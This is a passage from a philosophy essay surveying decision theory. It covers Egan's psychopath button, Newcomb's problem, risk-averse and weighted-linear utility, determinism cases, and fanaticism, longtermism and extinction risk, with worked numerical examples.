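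Arif Ahmed, a critic of causal theory, had argued along these lines in "Push the Button" (2012). He concluded that nobody with transitive preferences can both take two boxes and accept Egan's verdict. This is not a problem for evidential theorists, whose theory prefers blue to red. Egan's supporters could let the preference between two options depend on whether a third is available, or could accept that preferences sometimes go in a circle. But Williamson's argument elsewhere about relabelled lottery tickets makes circular preferences hard to defend.

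### Risk-averse causal theory

Causal theorists can also refuse to press the button without giving up anything distinctive of their theory. A theory of choice has to specify which probabilities a person should use and how to combine them with the values of the outcomes. Causal theory is distinctive in which probabilities it uses. Its usual formula averages the values, weighted by those probabilities, as expected utility theory does, but someone who thinks that rational people can be risk-averse may combine the same probabilities and values in another way.

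For example, suppose that Paul values gambles by weighted-linear utility, and that the outcomes −30, 0 and 10 have weights of 3, 1 and 0.9. The weights are an illustration and do not come from Williamson. With a credence of 0.1 in being a psychopath, pressing is worth

(0.1 × 3 × (−30) + 0.9 × 0.9 × 10) / (0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0.9) = −0.9 / 1.11,

or about −0.8. Not pressing is worth 0, so Paul should leave the button alone, even though the expected utility of pressing is 6. The weights never favour a stochastically dominated gamble over these three outcomes. Paul can also go on taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because that pays $1,000 more in every state, and any theory that respects dominance will favour it once his present credences are fixed. He therefore agrees with Egan about both cases.

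The result depends on how risk averse Paul is. If he used Buchak's formula with r(p) = p², pressing would be worth −30 + 0.81 × 40 = 2.4, and he should press.

*Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* (Solomon 2025) makes the general case for this sort of reply. It answers Jack Spencer and Ian Wells, who argue that causal theory goes wrong when a person's choice keeps undermining itself and a safe option is available. In their example, a person may take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. A predictor who likes to frustrate people has put $100 in B if they expected the person to take A, $100 in A if they expected B, and $50 in each box if they expected the envelope. The boxes always contain $100 in total, so at least one has an expected value of $50 or more. Causal theory with expected utility therefore never recommends the envelope, even though anyone who takes a box will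 probably find it empty.

Solomon argues that causal decision theory recommends the risky option only if we assume the person is indifferent to risk. Causal theorists can therefore accept risk aversion and take the envelope. If they think risk aversion is irrational, they can dismiss the intuition that one should play safe, since they already reject intuitions of that kind. He extends the argument to several other unstable cases.

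A risk-averse person in this example may still be unable to settle on the envelope. Suppose that utility is proportional to money, and that the person has a credence of 0.45 that the $100 is in A, 0.45 that it is in B, and 0.1 that each box has $50. Under Buchak's formula with r(p) = p², each box is worth only 25.25, so the envelope is better. But if the predictor is right 90% of the time, a person who decides on the envelope should become 90% confident that each box contains $50. If they split the other 10% equally between the $100 being in A and its being in B, the value of each box rises to 45.25, and they will want to change their mind. Under weighted-linear utility, with a weight of 1/(1 + √u) for an outcome of utility u, each box is worth 9.4 before the decision and 36.3 after it. The envelope is better both times, so the person can take it without wishing they had done otherwise.

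Paul, however, may be tempted to press again after deciding not to. With the weights above, pressing is worth more than 0 whenever his credence that he is a psychopath is below 1/11, or about 9%. If deciding not to press lowers his credence to 5%, pressing is worth about 4. A larger weight on death would prevent this, but Egan can always describe somebody even more confident of not being a psychopath. If that person's credence in being a psychopath were 1%, the weight on death would have to be more than 33 times the weight on the good outcome to remove the temptation.

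Risk aversion may also not explain why people think Paul should not press the button. A risk-averse causal theorist values the button the same as a machine that kills its user at random one time in ten, but most people seem to think that the evidence makes the button worse than the machine. The blue button is a clearer example. Its value, using the same weights for −31 and 9, is about −1.8, so the risk-averse Paul refuses to press it even though he would be 99% confident of surviving if he did. This blocks the two-button argument against Egan, but it is another verdict that many people will find odd. Risk aversion gives causal theorists a consistent way to refuse to press Egan's button, and perhaps a good one for people who are risk averse anyway, but it does not make them sensitive to the evidence that a choice provides.

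### Determinism

Causal decision theory has a separate problem if the laws of nature are deterministic, meaning that the distant past and the laws together settle everything that happens later. In a case Ahmed published in 2014, a person must choose between two bets on the proposition that the past determined them to take Bet 2.

| | The proposition is true | The proposition is false |
|---|---|---|
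| Bet 1 | Win $10 | Lose $1 |
| Bet 2 | Win $1 | Lose $10 |

Nobody can affect the past, and Bet 1 pays more in each column, so causal decision theory recommends it. But someone who is sure of determinism knows that everyone who takes Bet 1 loses $1 and everyone who takes Bet 2 wins $1, so taking Bet 1 seems foolish.

Sandgren and Williamson, in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, still think that rational people deliberate by asking what would happen if they took each option, as causal theory requires. They argue that deterministic cases only require us to separate the answers that are relevant to a decision from those that aren't. The person could win $10 only by choosing Bet 1 when the past had determined them to take Bet 2. That would break a law of nature, so Sandgren and Williamson propose that the person ignore the possibility. The person also ignores the possibility of losing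 $10, for the same reason. This leaves a loss of $1 from Bet 1 and a gain of $1 from Bet 2, so the person takes Bet 2.

Causal theory recommends denying Newtonian physics in another of Ahmed's cases, where a person wins $1 for correctly affirming or denying a deterministic theory such as Newton's. McNamara explains in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* that, on the standard account of counterfactuals, if the laws are deterministic, any difference in the present would have required either a violation of the laws or a change in the distant past. Suppose we keep the past fixed. If the theory is true and the person affirms it, it would have been false had they denied it, so denying it would also have won. If the theory is true and they deny it, it would have been false had they affirmed it, so they lose either way. Denying the theory therefore does as well as affirming it if the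 theory is true, and better if it is false.

On the standard account, the truth of deterministic laws is what Williamson and Sandgren call "modally fragile". Without this fragility, the value of affirming the theory would equal the person's credence that it is true, and the value of denying it would equal their credence that it is false, which seems right.

Solomon's doubts about Newcomb's problem concern their proposal for the first kind of case, which he calls Selective Causal Decision Theory. The difficulty may come from a predictor who works out the person's choice from the past and the laws of nature. If such a predictor cannot be wrong, taking both boxes and finding the million would require a broken law, and so would taking one box and finding it empty. A person who ignores both outcomes is left comparing $1 million with $1,000, and will take one box.

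Another defence starts from how a person's credences change as they decide, which also matters in Paul's case. In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco combines this with the idea that laws of nature act as predictors to answer Adam Elga's dilemma for causal theorists who accept determinism.

### Where Williamson ended up

In his thesis, Williamson calls the dispute between causal and evidential decision theory a standoff. One reason to think so is that each side's main argument depends on an assumption the other rejects. Evidential theorists point out that people who take one box end up richer, which is persuasive only if we compare people whom the predictor treated differently, while the causal theorists' argument that taking both boxes always adds $1,000 is persuasive only if we hold the contents of the opaque box fixed.

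For practical reasons, he nevertheless becomes what he calls a "conflicted evidentialist" in the thesis. This is compatible with his defence of causal theory against Egan, because an evidential theorist can agree that the psychopath button doesn't refute causal theory. A person who follows evidential theory will take one box and, with the numbers above, will not press the button. Williamson does not seem to have published a later statement of which theory he prefers.

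## Tiny probabilities, vast stakes and human extinction

Attitudes to risk matter a great deal when an action will probably achieve nothing but might achieve something enormous. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* (2022) describes such a choice, which he calls Dyson's Wager. A donor has $2,000 to give. One charity would spend it on bednets and certainly prevent one death from malaria. Another does speculative research into a form of computing that might support conscious minds in the very distant future. The donation has a tiny chance of making the research succeed and so bringing a vast number of blissful lives into existence.

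Suppose the chance is one in a billion, and success would create a trillion lives, each worth as much as the one the bednets would save. The research then has an expected value of 1,000 lives, so anyone who maximises expected value should fund it. A bigger prize would make up for worse odds. Fanaticism is the view that, for any sure good and any tiny probability, some large enough finite prize at that probability is better. In *Tiny probabilities of great value*, a fanatic would give up certain Utopia for a minuscule chance of Mega Utopia, if Mega Utopia were sufficiently better. Expected utility theory implies fanaticism whenever utility has no upper limit, because a chance p of any utility above u/p is better than a sure u.

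Longtermists, who think that effects on the far future matter most in many important choices, often reason similarly. Nick Bostrom argued in 2013 that humanity's future could be so large that cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth more than saving a hundred million lives.

Williamson rejects fanaticism. Bottomley and Williamson (2024), in *On the Offense against Fanaticism*, reply to Wilkinson's argument for it. According to their abstract on PhilPeople, stakes-sensitive attitudes to risk offer a way to resist that argument's core premises. The weights and numbers below are illustrations and do not come from the paper.

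### Why fanaticism is hard to avoid

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas imagine that God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a 99.9% chance of ten years, then keeps offering further swaps. Each one multiplies the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999, so each seems well worth making. After 50,000 swaps, the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of living for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years and will almost certainly die that night.

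A person can accept this result, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. They can be timid, and at some point refuse to accept a slightly lower chance of winning, however much larger the prize. Or they can have intransitive preferences, preferring each ticket to the one before it but the first ticket to the last. Williamson's argument about relabelled lottery tickets counts against intransitive preferences, so if he rejects fanaticism he has to defend some form of timidity.

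Another of Wilkinson's arguments assumes that multiplying all the payoffs in a choice by the same number never changes which option is better. If a one-in-a-billion chance of any prize, however large, is no better than saving 1,000 lives for certain, then it is also no better than saving one life, or than the smallest sure benefit. But a certain prize is better than a smaller certain benefit, so there must be a threshold probability between one in a billion and 100%. Just above this threshold, a large enough prize is better than saving 1,000 lives, while just below it, no prize is better than curing one headache. It seems absurd that a difference of one in a trillion in the probability could matter so much. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper, rejecting fanaticism here means accepting this extreme sensitivity to probabilities or a kind of inconsistency between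 high-stakes and low-stakes decisions.

A stakes-sensitive person denies the assumption about scale. The dollar version of the Allais gambles already gave a reason to deny it, apart from any wish to escape fanaticism. Whether denying it is enough to escape fanaticism depends on how the person's attitudes change as the stakes grow.

### Which weights avoid fanaticism

Take the fourth-root weights from the Allais example, where an outcome of utility u has weight 1/(1 + √u). These make a person stakes-sensitive, but they do not prevent fanaticism. A chance p of utility V, and otherwise 0, is as good as a sure 1 when

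p × (V − 1)/(1 + √V) = 1 − p.

The fraction simplifies to √V − 1, so V = 1/p². A one-in-a-million chance therefore needs a prize of 10¹², compared with 10⁶ under expected utility theory. However small the chance, some finite prize is enough for this person.

To avoid fanaticism, the weights have to fall so fast that weight times utility has an upper limit. Suppose an outcome of utility u has weight

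1,000 × (1 − e^(−u/1,000)) / u,

with a weight of 1 at zero. Weight times utility then approaches 1,000 but never reaches it, and the value of a chance p of any finite prize stays below 1,000p/(1 − p). For a one-in-a-million chance, that is about 0.001. Replacing 1,000 in the weights with another number k changes the limit to kp/(1 − p). The table compares these capped weights with the alternatives, giving the prize that makes each chance as good as a sure 1.

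| Chance of winning | Expected utility | Fourth-root weights | Capped weights, k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 10,000 | about 105 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 million | about 7,060 |
| 1 in a million | 1 million | 1 trillion | no finite prize |

The person with capped weights is much less cautious at 1 in 100 than the person with fourth-root weights, and behaves almost like someone who maximises expected utility. So we can't tell whether people are fanatical just from how risk averse they are in ordinary gambles.

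Capped weights also avoid the absurd threshold in the argument from scale. A prize with probability u/(u + k) or less is never better than a sure benefit of u, however large the prize, so the cut-off depends on what the person would give up. It is 1 in 1,001 for a sure benefit of 1, and lower for a smaller benefit. Nothing changes abruptly at the cut-off, because the prize required grows without limit as the probability falls towards it.

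But the cut-off also rises with the stakes. For a sure 1,000 it is 1/2, so this person would rather have 1,000 for certain than an even chance of any finite prize. A larger k only raises the amount at which this happens, because this person would still prefer a sure k to an even chance of any finite prize. Beckstead and Thomas warn that timidity tends to require implausibly extreme risk aversion, and this seems a fair example.

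If each year of life has a utility of 1, someone with fourth-root weights accepts every swap the devil offers. Someone with capped weights and k = 1,000 accepts the first six, which leaves them with a 99.4% chance of a million years. They then refuse to swap this for a 99.3% chance of ten million years, or of any finite number of years. Multiplying k by ten delays the refusal by one swap. I don't think the refusal is obviously right, but it is much less strange than accepting every swap and ending up with less than one chance in 10²¹.

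### Ancient Egypt and other complications

Another objection is that timid theories, including those with capped weights, make remote events relevant to choices that cannot affect them. Suppose past human lives add 100 billion to the utility of every outcome. Failure then leaves the world at 100 billion instead of 0, and its weight hardly differs from that of the other outcomes. A one-in-a-billion chance of about 1.01 billion becomes as good as a sure 1, almost exactly as expected utility theory implies, although no prize at those odds would be enough without the past lives. A donor would therefore need to know roughly how well things went in ancient Egypt before choosing between the charities.

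In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) argues that nobody can satisfy the intuitions against fanaticism in every case. A lottery with 1,000 tickets, each starting with a prize of 1,000, shows the kind of difficulty involved. At each step, the organisers can make the prize on one ticket enormously better, but must take 1 from the prize on each of the others. Someone who never accepts a small sure loss for a 1-in-1,000 chance of a huge gain will refuse every step. Yet after 1,000 steps, each improving a different ticket, every ticket would have a far better prize than it started with. The person must prefer that result to the original lottery, so their preferences go in a circle.

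Weighted-linear utility cannot produce such a circle, because it gives each gamble a single number. Its followers must therefore accept some of the steps, even if they cap the weights. Tarsney thinks people who dislike fanaticism should instead adopt an intermediate view, on which rational preferences can be incomplete and neither fanatical nor anti-fanatical.

Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, is more optimistic about rejecting fanaticism. He compares decision theories that go wrong at extreme probabilities and values to classical mechanics, which works well for medium-sized objects at moderate speeds. He also argues that fanatics face some of the same difficulties as their opponents. One problem for fanatics comes from gambles with no largest prize. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin until it lands tails, and wins utility 4ⁿ if that happens on toss n. With fourth-root weights, the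 game is better than any prize it offers, so the winner would always rather give back the prize and play again.

Stochastic dominance puts a further limit on the weights. Moving a little probability from an outcome x to a better outcome y improves a gamble of value v only if

w(y)(y − v) > w(x)(x − v),

where w is the weight and x and y stand for the outcomes' utilities. If gambles can have arbitrarily high values, this requires w(y) to be no greater than w(x). If they can have arbitrarily low values, it requires w(y) to be no less than w(x). When utilities have neither a floor nor a ceiling, the weights must therefore all be equal, which is expected utility theory again. Weights that fall as outcomes improve need a floor, a limit to how bad things can be. Anyone who thinks the amount of possible suffering has no limit cannot use them without sometimes favouring a dominated gamble.

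### Reducing the risk of extinction

Williamson does not seem to have published anything on longtermism or human extinction, but his formula has consequences for both. Suppose extinction has a utility of 0, a good future has a utility of 1 million, and the risk of extinction is 10%. The expected utility is 900,000, but with fourth-root weights the prospect's value is only about 8,911, because extinction has 99% of the total weight. Cutting the risk to 9.9% raises the value to about 9,010. Making the good future about 2.2% better would raise it by the same amount, whereas under expected utility theory a 0.11% improvement would be enough to match the cut in risk.

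The contrast is sharper with capped weights and k = 1,000. Cutting the risk to 9.9% raises the value from about 8,920 to 9,019, but no improvement in the good future, however large, could raise it above 9,000. A risk-averse longtermist therefore has a strong reason to prioritize survival over making the future better.

Unlike improving the long-run future, helping people now brings a benefit even if extinction follows. Suppose we could add the same amount to the utility of both outcomes. Under expected utility theory, this sure benefit would have to be 1,000 to match the cut in extinction risk. With capped weights, about 18 is enough, since the benefit makes the worst outcome less bad. With fourth-root weights, the figure is about 0.0001, an absurdly small amount that results from how steeply those weights fall near zero. On these numbers, risk aversion favours preventing extinction over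 improving the long-run future, but favours present benefits over both.

### Futures worse than extinction

The case for preventing extinction also depends on what survival would be like. Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, points out that any effort to secure a long happy future also increases the chance of a long miserable one, though perhaps by less. In the working paper *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, he grants longtermists their views about value and consequentialist ethics, but argues that they should use a decision theory that gives more weight to the worst cases. Such theories sometimes recommend hastening extinction. Many people will see this as a reason to reject the longtermists' assumptions, and Pettigrew does not say what we should conclude. He writes in the working paper's abstract that these theories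 do not recommend longtermist interventions, but in another version of the abstract he claims only that they do not always recommend them.

The weaker claim is easier to support. Let a good future have utility 1, extinction 0 and a miserable future −1, and suppose that survival would bring a 70% chance of the good future and a 30% chance of the miserable one. Survival has an expected utility of 0.4, so expected utility theory favours it. Now give misery a weight of 3 and the other outcomes a weight of 1. Survival is worth

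(0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3) / (0.7 + 0.3 × 3) = −0.125,

which is worse than extinction. With these weights, survival is better only if the chance of misery is below 25%.

Buchak's formula with r(p) = p² also makes certain extinction better than certain survival here, since survival is worth −0.02. But the two theories disagree about small changes in risk. Weighted-linear utility satisfies Betweenness, so if survival is worse than extinction, any shift of probability from extinction to survival makes things worse, whatever the current risk. Someone who follows it should therefore oppose cutting a 10% risk of extinction to 9.9%. Under Buchak's formula, the same cut is an improvement, from about −0.0702 to −0.0698, and small cuts remain improvements for any existing risk below about 48%. Her theory can thus favour reducing the risk of extinction even for someone who would most prefer extinction to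 be certain. If survival brought a 46% chance of misery, however, her formula would favour slightly raising a 10% risk, while expected utility theory would still favour lowering it.

### Wanting to make a difference

These calculations assign utilities and weights to whole outcomes, but some donors care about the difference they make. A one-in-a-million chance of saving a billion lives has an expected value of 1,000 lives. If fourth-root weights apply to the number of lives the donor saves, the chance is worth only about 0.03 of a life, because the donor will almost certainly save nobody. This donor should therefore save one person for certain, even if reducing extinction risk looks better when the same weights apply to whole outcomes.

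A donor who cared only about the difference they make could also ignore ancient Egypt, since past lives are the same whatever the donor does. But caring only about the difference made conflicts with stochastic dominance. In an example from *Better difference-making views*, two states are equally likely. A tornado strikes only in state a if nobody acts, and only in state b if someone does. The chance of a tornado is the same either way, but a person who especially dislikes making things worse will prefer not to act. They will still prefer not to act if acting also brings a small benefit in both states, even though acting then stochastically dominates doing nothing. A follower of weighted-linear utility who accepts dominance therefore cannot exclude remote events from the decision in this way.
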